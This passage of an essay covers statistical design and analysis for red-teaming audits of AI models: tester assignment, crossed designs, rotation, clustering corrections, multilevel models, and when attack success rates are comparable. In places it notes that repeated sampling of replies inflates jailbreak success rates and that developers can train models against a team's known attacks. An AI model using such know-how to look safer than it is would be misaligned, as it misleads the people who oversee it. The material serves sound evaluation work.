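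*The anchoring method*, a paper on survey statistics, cites a survey on fear of crime in which clustering doubled the variance of a typical estimate, mostly because of interviewers rather than neighbourhoods.

Random assignment can also break down during fieldwork. Daytime interviewers reach more people without jobs, and supervisors may send their best interviewers to the most difficult respondents. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* identifies such unplanned matching as a threat to its results. It also cites evidence that organisers can randomise interviewers within an area without much harm to the survey.

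In an audit, the tester is easily confounded with the model version. If one team succeeds in 12 percent of its attempts on an old model in March, and another team succeeds in 7 percent on a new model in September, the new model may be safer or the September team may be weaker. Assigning the best testers to the hardest target also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, and strong testers succeed in 30 percent of attempts on either one while average testers succeed in 10 percent. If the organisers think one model is harder to break and give it to the strong testers, leaving the other to average testers, it will look three times as vulnerable as the other.

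Auditors have less excuse than survey organisations for non-random assignment, because testers can switch models without travelling. Some tasks need particular people, such as Thai speakers or biologists, but organisers can still randomly assign the testers within each group to models.

### When random assignment is impossible

Sometimes the data already exist and nobody assigned anything at random. *The anchoring method* offers a partial remedy for surveys. It uses an anchor, a fact about the respondent that the interviewer can't influence, such as age. The analyst fits two equations together:

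anchor = average anchor + remainder

answer = average answer + interviewer's shift + remainder

An interviewer's shift appears only in the equation for the answer. The model allows a person's two remainders to be correlated because, for example, older people tend to report worse health.

Suppose an interviewer on the day shift speaks to people ten years older than average, and self-rated health falls by 0.02 points per year of age. These people's ratings should then be 0.20 points below average, whoever interviews them. If they are 0.25 points below, the method attributes only about 0.05 points to the interviewer. An analysis that ignored age would attribute the whole 0.25 to the interviewer, and a supervisor might retrain someone who had done nothing wrong.

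The researchers tested the method in simulations and on a large American telephone survey about health, using age, gender, race and education as anchors for self-rated health. *The anchoring method* acknowledges that few variables can serve as anchors, because an anchor has to be free of interviewer error and strongly correlated with the answer of interest. The method also corrects only for differences that the anchor captures, so it does not replace random assignment.

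An audit could use a similar correction if testers had worked on different tasks. A good anchor would measure how easy each task was, independent of the tester. One candidate is the success rate of a fixed set of automated attacks on the same task. If the automated attacks also succeeded often on a tester's tasks, the analyst would give the tester less credit for succeeding. Conversation length and the number of refusals would not work as anchors, because both depend on what the tester does.

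The correction is much less promising when each team has attacked a different model. Developers may train a new model to resist the program's attacks, while people can still get around its safeguards. The anchor would then make the new model look much harder to attack than it was for people, and the analyst would give its testers too much credit. The standard version also assumes measurements that follow a bell curve, whereas an attempt either succeeds or fails. Nobody appears to have tried anchoring on red-team data, and randomising is easier for a new audit.

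### One team for both models, or two

Survey organisations sometimes run back-checks, in which someone returns to ask the same respondents some of the questions again. Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026), in *Bounding Interviewer Effects*, used back-checks from nine large household surveys and found strong evidence of interviewer variance. Because auditors can reset a model, they can go further and use a crossed design, in which every tester attacks every model under comparison.

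Suppose 12 testers make 480 attempts on two models. In the crossed design, each tester makes 20 attempts on each model. With separate teams, six testers make 40 attempts each on the first model, and the other six make 40 each on the second. Either way, each model gets 240 attempts.

Three sources of variation affect the difference between the two success rates. Write T for the variance of testers' general skill, I for the variance of their particular advantage or disadvantage against one model, and R for the variance that remains between single attempts. With k testers in total and n attempts per model, the variance of the difference is:

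crossed design: 2I / k + 2R / n

separate teams: 4(T + I) / k + 2R / n

The crossed formula does not include T because testers' general skill cancels in the subtraction, as described for Anthropic's crowdworkers. With separate teams, T does not cancel. Only half of the testers work on each model, so both T and I also average out over fewer people.

For example, if T is 0.010, I is 0.004 and R is 0.146, testers' general success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The three variances add up to 0.16, the variance of a single attempt with a 20 percent chance of success.

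| Contribution to the variance of the difference | Crossed design | Separate teams |
|---|---|---|
| General skill (T) | 0 | 0.0033 |
| Advantage against one model (I) | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |
| Single attempts (R) | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| **Standard error of the difference** | **4.3 points** | **7.7 points** |

If the models truly differed by 10 points, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors in the crossed design but only 1.3 with separate teams. Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error with separate teams could not fall below 6.8 points. To reduce it to 4.3 points with the same 480 attempts, the organisers would need 84 testers instead of 12.

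The size of this advantage depends on how testers differ. If they were equally skilled overall and differed only in which model suited them, so that T were zero and I were 0.014, the standard error would be 6.0 points in the crossed design and still 7.7 with separate teams. The crossed design would then be better only because every tester contributes to both results. The crossed design requires both models to be available at the same time and every tester to be qualified to attack both.

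### Order and carry-over

Testers who attack two models may do better on the second because they have practised on the first. If everyone starts with the old model and practice raises success rates by 4 points, the new model will look 4 points more vulnerable than it is. The organisers can avoid this by randomly choosing half of the testers to start with the new model. Practice then raises the average success rate against each model by 2 points, so the difference between the models is correct.

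Having half of the testers start with each model doesn't make the comparison fair if they learn more from one model than from the other. Suppose testers who start with the old, weaker model discover tricks that raise their later success on the new one by 6 points, while those who start with the new model mostly learn what doesn't work and gain only 2 points on the old one. Averaged over all testers, success rises by 3 points on the new model and 1 point on the old one, so the comparison is off by 2 points even though the order was balanced. Statisticians call this a carry-over effect.

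An auditor can check for carry-over by comparing only the results from each tester's first model, since no earlier model could have affected them. But this discards half the data and compares separate teams, with a standard error of 8.4 points in the example, so it would detect only very large carry-over. Preventing carry-over is more practical. Testers can practise on a third model until they stop improving quickly, then switch between the two audited models every few attempts, so that they carry lessons in both directions. Hiding the models' names prevents reputations from influencing how hard testers try.

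With more than two models, the organisers also need to vary which model comes immediately before which. Four orders are enough for four models:

| Group of testers | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three testers | A | B | D | C |
| Three testers | B | C | A | D |
| Three testers | C | D | B | A |
| Three testers | D | A | C | B |

Across the four orders, each model appears once in each position and immediately follows each of the others exactly once. Twelve testers can be split evenly, with three assigned to each order.

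Graders may also carry something over from one transcript to the next. *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Biases Quality Assessment*, which accompanies a study of food-safety inspections, reports a correlation of 0.18 between the violations at one establishment and those at the inspector's previous stop. This is weak evidence of carry-over by itself, because a strict inspector would report many violations at both, and neighbouring establishments may be alike. But shuffling the transcripts is easy, and it prevents one model's replies from always following another's.

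### Spreading attempts to find more flaws

When the aim is to discover failures, the number of testers also matters because some testers may never find a given flaw, however many attempts they make. Suppose that, because of how they think, half of all testers have a 10 percent chance of finding a certain flaw on each attempt, and the other half never find it. A randomly chosen tester who makes n attempts misses the flaw with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. The middle column below shows the chance that at least one tester finds it in 100 attempts.

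| Testers | Attempts each | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance if the first ten attempts go to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 75% | 74% |
| 5 | 20 | 94% | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 98% | 0% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 0% |

With two testers, the main risk is that neither is the right kind of person, which happens a quarter of the time. Giving the same two people more attempts doesn't reduce that risk. With 20 testers, the chance that none is suitable is about one in a million. Each suitable tester has only five attempts and will probably fail, but there are usually about ten suitable testers.

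The argument against spreading attempts so thinly is that testers need time to learn what a model refuses, how it reacts to pressure and which kinds of request confuse it. The last column shows the results if nobody can find the flaw in their first ten attempts. Twenty testers with five attempts each would then never find it, and five testers would do much better than either two or ten. Real learning is more gradual, but testers who are new to a model and spend only ten minutes each on it will probably find only its obvious flaws. Many participants in the 217-person contest were slow to reach their first solution, which is consistent with this.

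Nobody appears to have published how a tester's chance of success changes from one attempt to the next on an unfamiliar model, so the best way to divide attempts among testers is unknown. Organisers can hedge by first giving many testers enough attempts to get used to the model, then giving more time to those whose transcripts contain promising leads. The extra attempts should not count towards a failure rate, because organisers chose these testers for their early success.

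### How interviewers change with experience

Learning continues after the first few attempts, but not all of it improves the data. Olson and colleagues report that interviewers speed up as they gain experience, a pattern found in several studies. *Improving the Quality of Adult Mortality Data Collected in Demographic Surveys* describes a survey in Senegal that compared two questionnaires about the survival of brothers and sisters. Within a month, the median interview time fell from 39.4 to 34.5 minutes for the new questionnaire and from 32.6 to 29.4 minutes for the standard one.

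Interviewers may get faster because they no longer fumble with the form, or because they skip introductions, read too quickly or accept vague answers. Olson and colleagues summarise a study of more than 100 outcomes in an American health survey, in which interviewer effects were larger among interviewers who worked faster. This doesn't prove that speed caused the differences, but it is a reason to check the work of people who become much faster.

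Testers can save effort in similar ways. After a few hundred attempts, they know which tactics usually work and may stop trying others. They may also abandon a conversation at the first sign of a refusal they have seen before. Their successes per hour could rise while the variety of their attacks falls, so supervisors should track both.

### Repeat visits by the same inspector

Survey researchers have published little on whether replacing experienced interviewers improves the data. Better evidence comes from studies of inspectors and auditors who return to the same factory, restaurant or company.

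*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Audit teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when a member had audited the supplier before, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same supplier and accounted for factories fixing problems between audits. The auditing firm chose auditors by language, availability and whether a team had a qualified leader, so it was not deliberately sending returning auditors to better factories.

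General experience had the opposite effect. Teams reported more violations when their longest-serving member had more years in the job, though each further year added less. Experience as an auditor seems to help, while familiarity with one factory seems to make auditors miss violations or let them pass. Several managers told the researchers that sending the same auditor back made audits faster and cheaper, which helps explain why firms do it.

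The drop on repeat visits was larger in Florida restaurant inspections. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that new inspectors reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than inspectors returning for a second visit, after accounting for differences in what inspectors looked for. They attribute this to inspectors paying closer attention the first time. They also found that restaurants adapt to their inspector, fixing what that inspector tends to notice.

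*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, a study of medical-device plants, found that the hazard of a recall was 21 percent higher on an investigator's second visit to a plant than on the first, and 57 percent higher on the third. This makes it less plausible that returning inspectors report fewer violations because they have learned to ignore trivial ones. Inspection results also became unreliable predictors of future recalls as investigators grew familiar with a plant. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) estimates that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent. That estimate assumes that repeat visits cause the extra recalls. Rotation would achieve less if regulators tended to send the same person back to troublesome plants.

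Financial audits provide the main counter-evidence. American rules require the partner who leads a public company's audit to step down periodically. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little support for the idea that a new partner brings a fresh look. Audit hours rose and fees fell after a mandatory change, but both trends later reversed. The study covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor. One possible reason the results differ from those for factory and restaurant inspections is that much of an audit team can stay when the partner leaves, while an inspection depends more on the one or two people who conduct it.

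Red-teaming resembles the factory and restaurant inspections more closely, since the individual tester does most of the searching. But some causes of the decline do not apply. A model that forgets each conversation can't befriend or bribe its tester, although the developer's employees could. A tester's attention is as likely to fade as a restaurant inspector's. Like the Florida restaurants, developers can also adapt to a regular team, in their case by training each new model against the team's previous attacks. The team's success rate would then fall faster than the model's real weaknesses disappeared. These are reasons to rotate testers, but the measured 4 percent and 13 to 18 percent are not forecasts for audits.

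### A rotation schedule and its cost

An organiser who audits a new model every few months could keep two-thirds of the team each time. The proposed schedule below, which nobody appears to have tested, uses groups of four testers and keeps each new group for three rounds.

| Round | Returning testers | New testers | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Groups A, B and C | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Groups B and C | Group D | 2 and 3 |
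| 3 | Groups C and D | Group E | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | Groups D and E | Group F | 4 and 5 |

The organisers would randomly assign the original 12 testers to groups A, B and C. If they dropped the weakest testers instead, the team would become more skilled each round, and later models would look worse. Within each group, two testers would start with the older model and two with the newer one.

Every tester attacks both models, so the standard error stays at the crossed design's 4.3 points despite the change of staff, and a change in the team isn't mistaken for a change in the model. If the older model is no longer available, the organisers have to compare this round's results with the previous round's. With the variances used above, the standard error is then 4.9 points if eight of the 12 testers return and 6.0 points if none do. If all 12 return, it is 4.3 again, but any skill they had gained since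 the last round would look like a weakness in the new model.

New testers should finish their scored attempts before they read anyone else's notes. Departing testers can then pass on what they know for use in a separate search for new flaws. Gipper and colleagues describe a similar handover at audit firms, where a successor shadows the lead partner before taking over.

Suppose an attempt takes half an hour and a new tester needs ten hours of training. A permanent team of 12 would need 120 hours per round if each tester made 20 attempts on the new model alone. Repeating those attempts on the older model would add another 120 hours, and training four newcomers would add 40, for a total of 280. Most of the extra time therefore goes to retesting the older model rather than to rotation. Halving the number of attempts on the older model would save 60 hours but raise the standard error of the comparison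 from 4.3 to 5.0 points.

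## Statistical models and what an audit should report

Some testers will succeed more often than others, however carefully organisers assign them, and the analysis has to account for those differences. In the example below, a failure rate that seems to lie between 16 and 24 percent could be anywhere from 11 to 29 percent.

### A worked interval

Suppose 12 testers each make 40 attempts on one AI model and succeed in 96 of the 480, or 20 percent. The testers' individual success counts are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 19.

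The textbook calculation treats all 480 attempts as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 480), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is 20 percent plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 16.4 to 23.6 percent.

But these testers' results differ by more than chance would explain. The usual estimate of ρ, the intra-tester correlation, is 0.10, so the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.10 = 4.9 and the standard error rises to 4.0 points.

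The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because the analyst estimates the variation between testers from only 12 people. Student's t distribution allows for this extra uncertainty. With 11 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of testers, the multiplier is 2.20 and the interval is about 11 to 29 percent.

When workloads are equal, the analyst can get the same standard error without calculating ρ by treating the 12 testers' success rates as 12 observations. Their standard deviation is 14 points, and dividing it by √12 gives 4.0 points.

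Anglin (2026) tested such corrections by simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The task was to measure how accurately a program classifies texts when each person has written several, which poses the same statistical problem. With 20 people, about 30 texts each and a ρ near 0.1, one type of interval contained the true value 93.0 percent of the time when it used only the effective sample size, and 94.7 percent when it was also adjusted for the degrees of freedom.

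Anglin also found that the plain interval, the estimate plus or minus a margin, performs badly when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. If the 12 testers had succeeded in only 2 percent of attempts, with the same ρ, their plain interval would run from −1 to 5 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that cannot go below zero, would run from 0.5 to 8 percent.

### A regression with several sources of variation

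The calculation above covers one source of clustering and one AI model. A real audit may also have several graders, topics and models. A multilevel logistic regression can handle them together:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁N + u + v + w + s

Here p is the probability that a grader marks an attempt as a success, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). N is 0 for the old AI model and 1 for the new one.

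| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
| β₀ | How easily a typical tester breaks the old model |
| β₁ | How much harder or easier the new model is to break |
| u (tester) | A tester's general skill and persistence |
| v (grader) | A grader's leniency or strictness |
| w (topic or prompt) | How easily a topic, or a prompt that testers reuse, produces failures |
| s (tester by model) | A tester's particular advantage against one model |

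The regression assumes that u, v, w and s each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates how widely each varies. In the 12-tester example, u has a standard deviation of about 0.84. A typical tester, with u at zero, succeeds in 17 percent of attempts. A tester one standard deviation above that succeeds in 32 percent, and a tester one below succeeds in 8 percent. The increase is larger than the decrease, so the average over all testers is 20 percent. Converting β₀ into a percentage gives the typical tester's 17 percent, so an analyst who reports it as the attack success rate will understate the rate.

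In *Modeling Interviewer Effects with Multilevel Models*, Hox (1992) applied a simpler version to a Dutch experiment with 20 interviewers and 515 respondents. The outcome was the pace of the interview, which averaged 3.2 questions a minute. The variance was 0.11 between interviewers and 0.68 within them, so ρ was 0.14. Interviews went faster by telephone than face to face, by an amount that varied between interviewers. In an audit, the term s similarly allows the difference between two AI models to vary from tester to tester. Estimating s requires a crossed design.

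Graders also need to score some of the same material. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews that a commercial AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored every batch, and a stricter one scored about half of each batch from May. The stricter reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower on the same batches. This lowered the later averages by about 0.4 standard deviations and hid most of the agent's improvement. After adjusting for the reviewers, they found that the overall score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

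They could make this adjustment only because both reviewers had scored the same batches. If each grader in an audit marks only one tester's work, no regression can separate u from v.

Audits that run for months may also need a term for each tester in each round, because a person's results can change over time. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* (Martin, Girling and colleagues, 2016) gives a medical example from 430 British general practices. For a measure of blood sugar, the correlation between two diabetic patients of the same practice was 0.035 if they were measured in the same year and 0.019 if they were measured in different years.

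An audit with twelve testers cannot estimate all these terms equally well, because the estimate of how much s varies would depend on just 12 differences. An analyst should start with the terms the design can separate, and report which sources of variation the audit couldn't measure. For example, Feffer and colleagues' regression could not measure differences between testers, because one AI attacker made all the attacks in their main experiment.

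### Two correlations with the same name

Software for logistic regression often reports an intra-class correlation that differs from the ρ in the design effect:

latent-scale correlation = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

Here σ² is the variance of u. The formula assumes that each attempt has a hidden, continuous score and succeeds when that score passes a threshold. The score also varies between attempts by the same tester, and the logistic curve fixes that variance at π²/3, or about 3.29. In the example, σ² is 0.71, so the latent-scale correlation is 0.71 / (0.71 + 3.29), or about 0.18.

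The success rate, however, averages zeros and ones rather than hidden scores, so its design effect depends on how strongly they are correlated within testers. That correlation is 0.10 in this example. Martin and colleagues therefore warn against putting the latent-scale value directly into the design effect. Doing so here would give a design effect of 7.9 instead of 4.9, and an interval of 9 to 31 percent instead of 11 to 29.

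The error grows as failures become rarer. If σ² stayed at 0.71 but the overall success rate fell to 2 percent, the latent-scale correlation would still be 0.18, but the correlation between the actual results would be about 0.02. The correct design effect would be about 1.7, and an auditor who used 0.18 would greatly overstate the uncertainty. For the same reason, a ρ measured on a model that fails often is a poor estimate of ρ for a model that rarely fails, even if the testers' skills differ just as much on the log-odds scale.

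An analyst can get the right value by fitting an ordinary linear multilevel regression to the zeros and ones, as Martin and colleagues did. Anyone who publishes a ρ should also state its scale. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for neonatal trials*, for example, states that its estimates for yes-or-no outcomes are on the observed scale.

### Choosing a method when testers are few

All the usual methods account for clustering, but several become unreliable with only a dozen testers. Here are the results for the example:

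| Method | 95% interval | Testers it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore who made each attempt | 16.4–23.6% | Testers who are all equally skilled |
| Treat testers as fixed | 16.6–23.4% | These 12 people |
| Clustered standard error, uncorrected | 12.4–27.6% | Similar testers, but the interval is too narrow |
| Testers' success rates with a t distribution | 11.1–28.9% | Similar testers |
| Wilson interval, adjusted for clustering and degrees of freedom | 12.6–30.2% | Similar testers |

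**Clustered standard errors** add up each tester's deviations from the overall success rate before calculating the variance. They require few assumptions but many testers. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) ran simulations with at least 100 clusters and found that confidence intervals based on these errors contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, while intervals that ignored clustering did so less often.

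In medical trials that randomise whole clinics or schools, having fewer clusters can make false positives more common. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reports simulations in which the treatment had no effect, so a sound test should have found an effect in only 5 percent of them. With six clusters and no correction, a method based on clustered standard errors found an effect in 18.5 percent. With 70 clusters, the rate was still about 6 percent.

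**Random-effects regressions**, such as the multilevel one above, did better in the same simulations, with a false-positive rate of about 8.5 percent for six clusters. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* advises small-sample corrections for random-effects regressions with fewer than 30 to 40 clusters, and for the clustered-error method with fewer than 40 to 50. Most audits would have fewer clusters than that.

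The choice of method still matters after the correction. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF* applied corrected versions of both methods to a ten-cluster trial. Both gave an estimated effect of 1.12 on a yes-or-no outcome, where 1 means no effect. But the interval ran from 0.29 to 4.31 with the random-effects regression and from 0.79 to 1.61 with the other method. An auditor should choose the method before seeing the results, to avoid picking whichever gives the narrower interval.

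**Analysing one success rate per tester** is less flexible but safer. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* describes this approach as particularly suitable when there are very few clusters, and notes that it needs no special correction. It is probably the best default for a simple audit with equal workloads. The multilevel regression is more useful when graders, topics or workloads also vary.

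**Bayesian regressions** combine the data with a prior, a statement of which values seemed plausible before the audit. The UK AI Security Institute has developed software to fit them, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it particularly for evaluations with little data. The paper's regressions use partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with few observations.

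Bayesian results can also answer questions that decision-makers often ask, such as how likely the failure rate is to exceed a safety limit. Suppose the limit is 25 percent and the prior is nearly flat, favouring no particular failure rate. The probability that the true rate exceeds the limit is about 12 percent after allowing for differences between the 12 testers. Ignoring those differences would lower the estimate to 0.3 percent.

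The prior for the variation between testers needs care because 12 testers provide little evidence about that variation. In the example, the data are compatible with any ρ from about 0.04 to 0.27. An informative prior based on earlier audits with similar testers could narrow this range. But an analyst who assumed the typical survey value of 0.02 would get an interval of 15 to 25 percent, which is far too narrow for these testers. A cautious analyst would repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

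### Which testers the result describes

**Treating testers as fixed** means asking how often these same 12 people would succeed if they repeated the exercise. Differences in their skill then add no uncertainty, and the interval is 16.6 to 23.4 percent. That interval is valid for a company that wants to know what its permanent team can do, but it does not apply to other people.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for test questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a particular test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions like them. NIST's announcement of the paper, *New Report*, explains that two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The researchers illustrate their multilevel approach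 with 22 models and three benchmarks. An audit can generalise over questions, testers or both, and the auditor should specify which.

Generalising to other testers is easiest to justify when organisers draw the 12 at random from a defined pool, such as everyone who passed a qualifying test. The interval can also be narrower if the pool is small. With 12 testers drawn at random from only 15, the standard error for the pool's average success rate would be 2.4 points instead of 4.0, because those 12 make up most of the pool.

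An organiser may have chosen experts because they broke earlier models, know one another or were free, so they are not a random sample of any population. The random-effects calculation still produces an interval, but it applies to a hypothetical population of people this organiser would recruit by repeating the same search. That interval may help to plan next year's audit, but it doesn't describe experts in general, let alone criminals, and no formula can correct for people the organiser would never have approached. For a small expert panel, treating the testers as fixed and publishing each person's results is usually more honest.

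When testers have unequal workloads, the auditor also has to decide whether to count every attempt equally or every tester equally. Suppose 11 testers each succeed in 4 of 40 attempts, and a twelfth succeeds in 200 of 400. Counting every attempt equally gives a success rate of 29 percent, while counting every tester equally gives 13 percent. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, a medical study of this problem, warns that random-effects regressions can give biased estimates of both averages when workload is related to results. The auditor should choose the average that suits the question and calculate it directly.

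### Borrowing ρ from earlier evaluations

Recent statistical work on AI evaluation mostly concerns clusters of questions rather than testers. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a random-effects regression to compare six models on 1,497 questions, and shows that the usual test for comparing two models on shared questions is a special case of this regression. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data and measures how much the result varies.

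*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well such methods work on real evaluations. One experiment used school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. The AI model's success depended heavily on the template (ρ = 0.74). A score based on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates.

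With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only about half the time. A cluster bootstrap raised this to 85 percent, but ten templates are too few to resample well. Qiu instead estimated ρ from a separate set of problems and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to 93 percent.

An auditor with few testers could use the same approach, taking ρ from earlier audits. In a second experiment, with programming tasks, Qiu found that results from as few as three earlier AI systems were enough to predict the precision of an evaluation for a typical new one. But ρ varied between systems, from about 0.007 to 0.073, so an earlier value is safer for planning an audit than for calculating its final result. For human testers, the earlier audits would also need recruitment, instructions and success rates similar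 to those of the new audit.

Qiu's correction failed for a different measure, whether the AI model solved a problem at least once in 16 tries. On the ten-template test, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76 percent of the time. Auditors should be wary of applying the design effect to measures of whether at least one attempt succeeded, which are common in red-teaming.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

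Two success rates may not be comparable even if their intervals are correct. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare. A medical study would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

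Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two methods for attacking AI models. The developers of one method reported a success rate of 89 percent, against 31 percent for the other. But their method generated 392 replies to each harmful request and picked the most promising, while the other generated one. The number of tries can account for much of an attack's apparent effectiveness. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, 83 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. That is close to the 88 percent that another study reported for the best of 17 specialised attacks, though the two studies used different graders.

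A study can fail the second condition if its test requests aren't harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Grading errors can also make a measurement invalid. If a grader catches a share h of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, then on average:

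reported rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

An auditor who has measured h and f can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

To see how the two conditions apply, suppose a company tested its old model with the 12 testers above and reported a success rate of 20 percent. It then tested a new model and reported 30 percent.

| | Old model | New model | Comparable? |
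|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of success | Usable instructions for a crime | Same | Yes |
| Harmful requests | List of 40 | Same list | Yes |
| Testers | 12 crowdworkers | 12 from the same platform, with the same screening | Yes, apart from chance |
| Counting | One try per request | Success in any of three tries | No |
| Grader's false alarms | 10% of harmless replies | 2% of harmless replies | No |

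The new model looks worse, but its testers had three tries at each request. The company's logs show that only 12 percent of first tries succeeded, so the new model looks much safer than the old one when only first tries are counted.

That conclusion would also be premature. Suppose experts regrade a random sample and find that the grading program catches 90 percent of true failures for both models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the old model's acceptable responses and only 2 percent of the new one's, perhaps because it mistakes long refusals for compliance. The corrected failure rates are (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5 percent, for the old model and (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 11.4 percent, for the new one. Grading errors therefore account for about 7 of the 8 percentage points of measured improvement. The correction also makes the estimates less precise, especially if the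 experts regraded only a small sample.

Chouldechova and colleagues focus mainly on bias, so an audit that satisfies their conditions still needs an interval that allows for differences between testers. Their second condition is also hard to apply when people disagree about what counts as harmful, because there is no agreed true rate. The auditor can then report results under each defensible definition and check whether the comparison holds under all of them.

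### The best tester and the average tester

In security, an average can seem irrelevant because a criminal needs only one method that works, and if someone publishes it, people with no skill can copy it. On this view, the tester who succeeded 19 times in 40 matters more than the other 11 testers combined.

This objection is largely right for deliberate misuse. If a model must never reveal how to make a weapon, an average that includes many unskilled testers is falsely reassuring. The average matters more for harm that ordinary users encounter by accident, such as bad medical advice. It is also better for tracking changes between models, because the best result depends heavily on how many people took part.

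If skill varies as much as in the 12-tester example, the best of three testers would be expected to succeed in roughly 30 percent of attempts, the best of 12 in 45 percent and the best of 48 in 57 percent, even though the AI model is the same. A company that published only the best result could therefore make a new model look safer by hiring fewer testers.

The tester with the highest score in a group has usually had some good luck. In the example, the top tester had an observed success rate of 47.5 percent, and a simple form of partial pooling reduces the estimate to about 42 percent.

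A more direct check is to give the top tester another 40 attempts and report those separately. If 17 succeed, the tester's estimated success rate is 42.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 28 to 58 percent. The team's average excludes these attempts, as it does other follow-up attempts.

An auditor can report both results: "Twelve testers succeeded in 20 percent of attempts on average (95 percent interval for similar testers, 11 to 29 percent). The most successful tester then succeeded in 17 of 40 new attempts." The auditor should also describe the most serious failure, whoever found it, because a rare success on a serious harm may matter more than a high success rate on a trivial one.

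### What to report

Readers need enough detail to check these calculations and decide whether two audits are comparable. Kim and colleagues report that testers in their South Korean study averaged 4.1 attempts and 2.6 successes each. They also report that attempts averaged 6.7 turns and ranged from 1 to 26, which helps readers judge how much effort an attempt involved. But calculating ρ requires each tester's number of attempts and successes, not just the averages.

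Organisers can publish results by tester without naming anyone. Colleagues may still recognise a member of a small team from an age, profession or nationality, so the organisers should leave such details out of the table of individual results. They should also tell testers before the audit what they intend to publish. If the table would still identify someone, the organisers can instead publish ρ and the range of results, and give the full data to an independent reviewer.

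The list below uses the 12-tester audit as an example, with invented details.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | How many started and finished | 14 started; 12 finished |
| Attempts per tester | Each person's total, and how repeated prompts count | 40 each; repeats of one prompt count once |
| Selection | Where testers came from, how organisers chose them, and whom they represent | Random draw from 90 crowdworkers who passed a test |
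| Training | Length, content and any practice on other models | Four hours, including practice on a model with known flaws |
| Instructions | Full text or a detailed description, with time limits and pay | Text published; 20 minutes per attempt; hourly pay |
| Assignment | Who attacked which model, in what order, and whether the choice was random | All 12 attacked the same model; random order of topics |
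| Variance between testers | ρ, its scale and its uncertainty | 0.10 on the observed scale; 95% interval 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Variance between graders | Number of graders, their agreement on shared transcripts, and their separate failure rates | Three graders; 60 shared transcripts; kappa 0.62; failure rates of 18%, 20% and 25% on those transcripts |
| Success rate | What counts as a success, the interval, and the testers to whom it applies | 20% of attempts; 11–29% for similar crowdworkers |
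| Results by tester | Attempts and successes for each person, without names | Successes out of 40: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10, 13, 16, 19 |
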